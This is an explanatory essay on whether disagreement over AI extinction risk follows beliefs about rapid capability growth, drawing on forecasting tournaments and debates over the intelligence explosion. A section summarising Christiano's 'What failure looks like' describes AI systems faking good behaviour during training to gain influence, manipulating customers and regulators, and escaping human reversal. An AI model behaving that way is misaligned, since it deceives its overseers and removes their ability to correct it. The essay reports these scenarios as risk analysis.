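# Whether disagreement over AI extinction risk follows beliefs about rapid capability growth

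## The question and how it can be tested

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity this century differ enormously, even among people who have studied the subject together. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that their first estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 ran from 0.0000001% to 65%, though the lowest was a typing error by someone who meant one in a million. The final estimates still ran from 0.0001% to 55%, a ratio of more than half a million. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, but the medians of the two sides began 250-fold apart.

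One explanation for the disagreement over AI extinction risk is that people expect AI to improve at different speeds. Those who expect very fast improvement, perhaps because AI improves itself, think there would be little time to notice a problem and fix it, while those who expect something more like ordinary technological progress think there would be decades. If this fully explains the dispute, it should mostly disappear once both sides agree on the pace. Rival explanations are that people disagree about what goals AI systems would have and how well humans would respond, or about how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

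### Who is forecasting

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of people. One kind is superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the exact criteria vary slightly between studies. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody knows how accurate superforecasters are on questions that close in 2100.

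Domain experts are people who work on the risks being forecast. The institute recruited both kinds for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts there as typically coming from academic departments, research labs and think tanks. Not all of them were experts in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, counts 89 experts in total but says the medians for AI risk come from only about 30 of them.

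The 2023 collaboration had eleven concerned participants and eleven skeptics. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The large gap between the two groups resulted from how the institute selected them, since it picked them because they disagreed about the risk.

### What counts as a disaster

A risk estimate means little without the outcome it refers to, and researchers have asked about several:

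- Extinction. In the 2022 tournament this meant a human population below 5,000.
- Catastrophe. In the same tournament, more than 10% of humans dying within five years.
- Existential catastrophe. In the 2023 collaboration this meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either world output under $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive throughout. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.
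- An "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. This is the wording in surveys of AI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, supposing that someone develops AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. That supposition already grants part of what the forecasters disagree about.

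Confusing catastrophe with extinction can make people appear to disagree when they don't. By Hadshar's figures, the tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 12% to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to extinction, while the superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimates are roughly six to eight times as high for the same outcome, but over thirty times as high if their catastrophe figure is compared with the superforecasters' extinction figure.

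The 2023 collaboration counted AI as the cause of a catastrophe if a panel judged that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This definition probably covers both an AI system acting on its own and a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, though the terrorist would not obviously need AI that improves itself.

### Four beliefs about speed

"Rapid capability growth" is an umbrella term for four separate beliefs:

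- Early arrival: AI reaches some stated level of ability soon. Expected dates of this kind go by the name of timelines. A common target in surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Fast takeoff: AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whenever that process starts.
- Recursive self-improvement: AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds the next. If this produces a very fast rise in ability, the result is an intelligence explosion.
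- Explosive economic growth: the usual threshold is transformative growth, meaning world output growing by more than 15% in a single year. The 2023 collaboration measured this from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not count.

People often hold these beliefs together, but they don't have to. Someone can expect HLMI in 2032 and a slow takeoff afterwards, because every further step needs more chips and electricity. Someone else can expect HLMI in 2090 and think machines will far surpass humans within a month. Self-improvement could also happen but have only a modest effect, if each round slightly shortens the next for a while and then the gains run out.

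Economic growth can also vary separately from the other three. An intelligence explosion might barely change economic statistics for years, because the new ability would be confined to data centres while robots, factories and permits lagged behind. Vincent (an alias, like all the participants' names), a member of the concerned group, thought that growth "may remain gradual even as we approach very dangerous capabilities". Conversely, output might grow explosively without any AI improving itself if firms ran hundreds of millions of copies of a system no cleverer than a good engineer.

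The skeptic group held one of these mixed positions. Its median member gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, yet thought transformative growth by 2070 very unlikely. The different dates explain some of the gap between these forecasts, but the group generally expected powerful AI to arrive.

### What "tracks" could mean

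The claim that risk estimates track beliefs about growth can mean at least three things:

- Group difference: the people who worry more about AI also, as a group, expect faster growth.
- Correlation: across individuals, a higher growth forecast tends to go with a higher risk forecast.
- Closing the gap: if people with low risk estimates accepted the growth forecasts of people with high ones, their risk estimates would rise to match.

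Beliefs about rapid capability growth would explain the disagreement only if accounting for them closed the gap in risk estimates. A group difference or a correlation can arise because something else, possibly familiarity with AI safety arguments, raises or lowers both expectations of growth and estimates of risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Someone who has read the AI safety literature for years has probably met arguments both for fast takeoff and for AI having dangerous goals. Reading them may raise that person's forecasts of growth and risk without either forecast depending on the other.

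If researchers pick two groups from opposite ends of a debate, and the groups differ on both questions, the pooled answers will correlate even if the two beliefs are unrelated within each group. Rosenberg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between risk and growth forecasts. Given how the institute recruited the participants, this correlation adds less evidence than it seems to beyond the difference between the groups.

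### The substitution test

Testing whether the gap closes takes conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the supposition that some other event happens. A person's overall risk estimate is then a weighted average:

risk = (chance of growth × risk if growth happens) + (chance of no growth × risk if it does not)

The substitution test replaces one person's chance of growth with the other side's, keeps both of that person's conditional forecasts, and recalculates the total.

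Rosenberg and colleagues invented two forecasters to illustrate a disagreement that one question explains almost completely. Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. They also disagree about whether AI will cause transformative growth by 2030, which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob a 44% chance. But they almost agree on the extinction risk with and without that growth. If it happens, both put the risk at 90%. If it does not, Alice puts the risk at about 0.1% and Bob at about 0.7%.

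Alice's own figures give an extinction risk of 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 1%. Replacing her 1% probability for the growth premise with Bob's 44% gives 0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 0.1%, or 39.7%, which shrinks the gap between their estimates from 39 percentage points to less than one. Similarly, replacing Bob's 44% with Alice's 1% lowers his estimate to about 1.6%. If the growth premise explained all of the disagreement, real data would show this same pattern.

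Suppose another pair, Lena and Omar, have the same growth forecasts. Lena doubts instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A booming AI economy would therefore worry her only a little. Omar thinks AI with the wrong goals is dangerous at almost any pace of growth.

| | Alice | Bob | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
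| Chance of transformative growth | 1% | 44% | 1% | 44% |
| Risk if it happens | 90% | 90% | 2% | 50% |
| Risk if it does not | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 32% |
| Overall risk | 1% | 40% | 0.1% | 40% |
| Overall risk with the partner's growth forecast | 40% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 32% |

A survey of many people like Lena and Omar would find a large group difference and a strong correlation, much as a survey of people like Alice and Bob would. But if Lena adopted the higher growth forecast, her overall risk estimate would still be 39 points below Omar's. Their disagreement comes from the two middle rows, which a survey that asked only about growth and overall risk would not cover.

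The institute's own measures are related to this test but serve a different purpose. The institute looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk, and scored them in two ways. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the risk. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to shrink or widen the disagreement between two people. For Alice and Bob, the growth question reaches 99.3% of the highest possible VOD.

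Both scores weight each answer by how likely it is, so the question can have a low VOI for someone who gives explosive growth a 1% chance, even if a "yes" would greatly change their view. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a variant that combines one group's updates with the other group's probabilities, and describes further work along these lines under the name "counterpart credences". These are close to the substitution test, but they measure how much someone would expect to learn, while the substitution test gives the new risk estimate.

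### Reading the result

The answer can depend on the scale. When Lena adopts Omar's growth forecast, her estimate rises about eightfold, but that increase closes about 2% of the gap between their estimates, measured in percentage points. For very low estimates, it seems best to give both figures.

How much a belief explains a disagreement can also depend on whose belief is changed. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a second invented pair, who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, will arrive. The believer is 99% sure that it will, and puts the risk at 60% whether it does or not. The doubter gives AGI a 1% chance, and puts the risk at 60% with it and 0.4% without it. Adopting the believer's 99% would raise the doubter's overall risk estimate from 1% to 59%, but adopting the doubter's 1% would leave the believer's at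 60%. So beliefs about growth might be the main reason skeptics' estimates are low without being the main reason concerned people's estimates are high, or the reverse.

A harder problem is how to interpret the conditional forecasts. Participants asked "What is the risk if transformative growth happens?" could estimate the effect of growth alone, with everything else held equal, or the risk in a world where such growth has happened, including whatever else must be true there. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants did the latter. They give the example that new AI rules might lower the risk, but news that a government had passed them could still raise someone's estimate, because it suggests that AI had become alarming enough to prompt regulation.

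For growth, this can reverse the sign, so that a higher growth forecast lowers the risk estimate. Vincent put the risk at 60% with transformative growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that growth on that scale would indicate very powerful AI. Stella, also in the concerned group, put it at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella took such growth to mean that people had learned to control very capable systems.

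The test also holds the conditional forecasts fixed. But whatever persuaded a skeptic that explosive growth had a 44% chance, perhaps a startling advance in AI, might also change their view of how dangerous that growth would be. The recalculated figure is therefore a poor prediction of what the skeptic would say after changing their mind. It does measure how much of today's gap comes from the growth forecast, given the skeptic's other current beliefs.

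## Three explanations of why estimates differ

### An intelligence explosion

The argument that AI could quickly leave humans behind goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
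4. Each better machine could design a still better one, and the result would be an intelligence explosion.

Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the repetition in the last step implicit. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

None of these steps gives a reason to expect disaster. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his condition that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument from superintelligence to danger has to assume that greater intelligence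 does not bring benevolence. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have held that it does, because more rational beings would understand morality better and act on it.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's reasoning a more careful form. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something like a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

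The step to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the thesis that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in proportion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought doubting this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

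Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds a model of how fast AI could improve and an account of how that speed could lead to catastrophe. In the model, the rate of improvement is the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort and finds the next improvement half as difficult, its rate of improvement quadruples. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the resulting timeline, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

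Bostrom argued that at anything like that speed, one project would probably get far enough ahead to dominate the world. Two further premises make this dangerous, instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis. The latter holds that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made a similar argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of "a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion".

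### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. What he doubts is the singularity hypothesis, on which self-improving AI then accelerates until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he notes, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. He gives five reasons for doubt:

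- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth this fast is an extraordinary claim.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one.
- One bottleneck is enough. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.
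- Physical limits apply. Chips overheat, new factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

These reasons put the burden of proof on those who argue for an explosion, but as Thorstad acknowledges, they don't show that one is impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and used the milder "undersupported" in the published version.

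The point about ideas is weaker than it looks, because the models that produce explosions often include it already. Ord sets out one that several recent papers use:

growth in AI efficiency ∝ (research labour)^λ × (current efficiency)^(1−β)

Here λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers add when they duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, efficiency has an exponent of 1−β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. But once AI does the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The exponent becomes 1+λ−β, and growth is explosive whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2; if the values are swapped, it is 0.8. Predicting whether growth will be explosive therefore requires knowing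 how much extra AI labour helps as well as how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord adds that the model includes increases in the amount of AI labour, but not in how intelligent each system is.

Ord also points out that the Elo ratings in the chess example are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and it isn't clear which scale is the natural one for intelligence. Thorstad had invited his opponents to name a plausible metric that shows exponential gains. The odds of winning seem to be one, as does the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures. Ord warns, though, that even an infinite score on METR's measure would not show that a system was as intelligent as a human.

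Another reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*, makes some concessions to recent philosophical critics. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to support. It also offers a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

Ord himself thinks the most extreme growth is harder to get than recent models suggest. Growth can't head towards infinity in a finite time unless each round of improvement takes almost no time, and training runs and chip design probably have some minimum duration. He finds it quite plausible that AI progress would accelerate to a very fast exponential and later level off. This partly concedes Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, but it may not be very reassuring, because capability that doubled every month would still grow a thousandfold in ten months.

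What Thorstad says about risk is narrower than "AI risk depends on the singularity". He says that the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument depends on it. He names other arguments that do not, by Joseph Carlsmith, by Ajeya Cotra, and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, and he commends the effort to do without the hypothesis. In his view these arguments face three extra hurdles:

- If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how AI would come to dominate.
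- If AI has less extraordinary powers, it is harder to see how it could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith relies on abilities such as hacking, earning money and gaining social influence. Thorstad points out that even deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one.
- If the threat is further away, it is harder to show that people should act on it now.

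The last hurdle concerns what to do about the risk and hardly affects its size. More importantly, Thorstad assesses arguments and doesn't attribute a numerical estimate to anyone, so his assessment doesn't show whether a particular forecaster's 20% estimate depends on an intelligence explosion. That forecaster's conditional forecasts could help show this.

If the growth explanation is right, people with low estimates should think an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but that catastrophe would be likely if one happened. People with high estimates should be much less worried if they assume there won't be one. The two sides should also differ more on self-improvement and takeoff speed than on when AI will reach human level, since Thorstad's objections don't apply to that date.

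### Goals, power and human responses

Someone can reject the intelligence explosion and still expect things to go very badly. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this case in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described a failure in two parts, both of which can unfold over years while AI spreads through the economy. He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

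In the first part, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live a good life, because only the first gives quick feedback for trial and error. So companies use AI to raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People fix such problems for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct. People do get richer for a while, and there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

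The second part, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would perform well in training as a way to gain it. Testing whether systems seem nice could then favour those best at seeming nice. Such systems would make themselves useful until society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might set off a cascade of failures, and the systems would have little reason to keep cooperating.

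Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He found it reassuring that developers modify successful systems gradually, which might get the goals roughly right before a system is sophisticated enough to fake them. But he was "scared even if we have several years".

In this scenario, much depends on how people respond. Christiano thought that governments might not act without a clear warning, and that promptly fixing every small failure could prevent the medium-sized failures that would provide one. Acting late may also fail. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, humans would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change.

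The "whimper" in the first part of Christiano's story may not count in every forecast. People lose control of the future in it but don't necessarily die, and the 2023 collaboration defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a very long collapse. Someone could find the "whimper" convincing and still give existential catastrophe a low probability under that definition.

Christiano also said, in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that you could drop almost any single factor he discussed and still "be left with some risk". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites two earlier works, one by Barrett and Baum and one by Sotala, in which they complain that readers often mistake a set of separate paths to catastrophe for a single story.

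Ruling out an intelligence explosion can lower a risk estimate much more if every path to catastrophe needs one than if only some do. Suppose there are three independent paths, each with a 10% chance, and only one needs an explosion. The total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Ruling out the explosion removes that path and leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If every path needed an explosion, ruling it out would reduce the total to zero.

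Beliefs about AI's goals can also keep risk estimates low among people who expect rapid growth. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technologists. Six of the optimistic arguments about existential risk included the point that people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI would lack the drives that might lead it to harm humanity. Someone who accepts that argument has little reason to be alarmed by a forecast that AI will improve quickly.

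If beliefs about goals, power and responses explain the disagreement, people who agree about growth should still disagree about risk, as Lena and Omar would if either adopted the other's growth forecast. We should also find people who expect slow growth and high risk, as Christiano's story allows, and others who expect fast growth and low risk. The two sides should disagree most about whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, whether those systems could defeat human resistance, and whether governments would act in time.

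### Habits of judgment

People may also disagree because they find different kinds of evidence persuasive, whatever the subject. Some are willing to accept an unfamiliar conclusion if each step of the theoretical argument for it seems plausible. Others want to know how often similar predictions have come true.

Chalmers defends the theoretical approach. He admits his subject is speculative but thinks people can still reason about it with "at least a modicum of rigour". If the premises are written out, an opponent has to say which one is false and accept what follows from denying it. He also thinks even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would justify thinking hard about it, because the outcome would matter so much.

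Thorstad argues that a claim with a low prior probability needs extraordinary evidence, however sensible the argument for it sounds. One of his examples is a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth later slowed. He extends the criticism beyond AI in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview on the Into AI Safety podcast, which covers similar patterns of argument in other longtermist claims (those that give great weight to effects on the distant future).

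Trusting history doesn't always lead to a low estimate. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that population and economic growth rates have increased substantially over the last million years. Someone who uses that record as a guide might expect another acceleration, while someone who looks at drug discovery or twentieth-century population will expect the growth to run out. Choosing between these records is partly a matter of judgment.

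Small differences in how much people trust each step of an argument can multiply into a large difference in their final estimates. Suppose catastrophe requires six things to happen. One person assigns each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another assigns each 40%. Their estimates are 26% and 0.4%, a 64-fold difference, although neither thinks any single step is especially unlikely. If the second person adopts the first's 80% for any one step, whether it concerns capability growth, AI goals or government, their estimate doubles to 0.8%, but this closes less than 2% of the gap in percentage points.

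If general habits of judgment explain the gap, settling any single question about AI should not close it. The same could be true if the gap comes from disagreements about goals, power and responses, because people could have six unrelated disagreements about AI. But if habits of judgment are responsible, people with low estimates for AI should also tend to give lower estimates for other unprecedented events, including ones unrelated to computers, and this pattern should distinguish the two explanations. Evidence about one premise should also have a limited effect on someone who mainly objects to long arguments of this kind. The case for an intelligence explosion is itself a theoretical argument, so distrust of such arguments could lower both growth forecasts and risk forecasts.

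### Where the explanations combine

Rapid capability growth may be dangerous mainly because it leaves people too little time to respond. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a fast takeoff would leave very little time to work out how to control AI, unless researchers had already done so. The same work says that a takeoff this fast may be unachievable.

Ord describes several ways recursive self-improvement could make a catastrophe more likely. AI abilities might advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's understanding. Bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones. A lead of a few months over a rival could become a decisive advantage. One AI system with the wrong goals might also corrupt all of its successors. Most of these mechanisms could lead to a catastrophe only if something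 else were also true, such as the AI having dangerous goals or its developers being unable to control it.

The same change in growth forecasts can move one person's risk estimate by many percentage points and another's by less than one. Suppose two people agree that human defences against AI with dangerous goals would have an 80% chance of failing after a fast takeoff and a 20% chance after a slow one. One thinks AI has a 50% chance of having dangerous goals, and so puts the risk at 40% with a fast takeoff and 10% with a slow one. The other thinks the chance is 1%, and so puts the risk at 0.8% and 0.2%. A fast takeoff quadruples both estimates, but they remain far apart at either speed because the two people disagree about how likely dangerous goals are.

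Christiano's view has the same structure. He wrote that fast takeoff "can be a key risk factor" and would make both parts of his story worse. With a fast enough takeoff, much the same basic problems would occur inside one AI lab instead of across the world. If he became convinced that progress would be slow, he would presumably lower his estimate, but not to near zero.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy show how the explanations can overlap in one dispute. Koçak and colleagues compared what the two said in separate episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and found three basic disagreements:

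- Will AI abilities arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? LeCun expects them to.
- Could a large number of well-behaved AI systems make failures recoverable? LeCun thinks so, while Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure allows no second chance.
- Does history apply? LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy's objection is that this record comes from failures people survived.

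The first of these is about growth, the second about human defences, and the third about what counts as evidence. Four smaller disagreements in the same comparison came from the question about gradual arrival. Agreeing on speed would therefore remove much of what the two argue about, but it would leave the questions about recovery and history.

Koçak and colleagues classified the basic disagreements between optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. About 40% were causal, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. These figures suggest that the dispute is mostly about what will happen and why. They can't show how much of the dispute depends on beliefs about rapid capability growth, because the causal category can include both whether AI could keep improving itself and whether people could keep it under control.

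## The 2022 tournament and its forecasts of AI progress

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast both catastrophes and AI progress, so their answers allow a first check on whether disagreement over AI extinction risk follows beliefs about rapid capability growth. The tournament ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How it worked

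Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, for a total of 169 participants. The first two figures may be swapped, since Hadshar's table of AI forecasts has answers from 88 superforecasters.

All participants forecast the chance of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with an economist who helped run the tournament, Karger describes four stages:

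1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined teams of people like themselves and revised their forecasts. Experts from all the fields worked together.
3. The organisers combined superforecasters and experts into mixed teams, which revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

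Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion and attempts at persuasion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger remembers an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion, after which the two got no further. The experts became less worried about extinction from AI during the tournament, but Karger isn't sure whether the arguments or the news caused this.

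### Scoring questions that nobody can check

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accurate forecasters once the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A forecaster who correctly predicted extinction also could not collect a prize.

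For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers. If the experts' median was 3%, a prediction of 4% would score better than one of 20%, whatever either participant believed about the risk. The method relies on people who are good at predicting others' answers also being good at forecasting events. Hadshar says there is some evidence of a link with short-range accuracy, but it is unclear whether the link extends to long-range questions.

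In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts, and the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%. This pattern may not mean that better forecasters worry less. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another, and they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. Someone with an unusually high estimate who assumes that others roughly agree will score badly even if the estimate is right.

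### AI compared with other dangers

Beliefs about rapid capability growth might explain disagreement over AI risk, but they give no reason to expect a similar disagreement about nuclear war or asteroids. The table combines medians from Hadshar and from Karger's interview. "Experts" means specialists in the risk concerned, except in the last three rows, where it means experts from all fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
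|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

Specialists' estimates of extinction risk are several times higher than superforecasters'. The ratio is nearly the same for nuclear weapons as for AI, although nuclear weapons don't improve themselves, so the gap probably isn't due only to beliefs about AI progress. People who already fear a particular danger may choose to study it, or the two groups may handle unprecedented events differently. Both groups agree about asteroids and other natural causes, which have a long record to use as a base rate. Karger takes this agreement as evidence that experts don't simply give higher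 numbers for everything.

In percentage points, the disagreement is still much larger for AI extinction (2.6 points) than for nuclear extinction (0.4 points). The nuclear comparison also includes only about ten specialists.

The organisers asked about biological risks only in a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians, which add up to 1.8% for a catastrophe by 2100 and about 0.012% for extinction. The superforecasters therefore thought extinction from AI was about thirty times as likely as extinction from a pathogen. They were more sceptical about AI risk than the AI experts were, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

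### When powerful AI would arrive

The two groups differed much less about AI's abilities than about its dangers:

| Forecast (medians) | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 |
| An AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| One AI system passes four demanding tests | 2046 | 2060 |
| Spending on the largest AI training run by 2024 | $65 million | $35 million |
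| Nick Bostrom says by 2050 that AGI exists | 46% | 20.5% |
| Nick Bostrom says by 2100 that AGI exists | 87% | 74.8% |
| Transformative growth by 2100 | 25% | 2.75% |

The tournament defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass all four tests. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to catch it out, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) gives wide 90% intervals around both dates, from 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and from 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts.

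A 14-year difference in when the two groups expect advanced AI can't explain much of an eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk. Suppose both groups thought advanced AI brought the same small risk of extinction each year after it arrived. The experts would count 54 years of risk before 2100 and the superforecasters 40, so the experts' total would be only about 1.35 times as high. Early arrival would matter more only if the danger depended on the date in some other way, for example because later arrival gives people more time to prepare.

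Only nine AI experts forecast the date of advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question. The experts' forecasts for advanced AI also diverged during the tournament, as their standard deviation rose by 35%, while the superforecasters' fell by 38%.

The forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked directly in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and AI experts gave 20%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Yet the superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would recognise AGI by 2050. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. Relying heavily on any one of these figures would be unwise.

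*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also estimates the superforecasters' timelines by putting their forecasts of computing prices and spending into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model estimates when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. The superforecasters' inputs imply a chance of about 20% that this happens by 2050 and 61% by 2100, while Cotra's own 2020 inputs gave 46% and 78%. The paper attributes most of the difference to different assumptions about how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast spending on the biggest training runs grows.

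The same inputs imply about a 35% chance that the computing power will be affordable by 2070. When the survey asked superforecasters directly how likely transformative growth was by then, their median answer was 3.8%. Forecasts about hardware therefore explain only part of their doubts. They may have rejected Cotra's assumptions about how much computing is needed, thought that affordable computing would not be enough, or expected AI to arrive without causing such growth.

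### How fast the economy would grow

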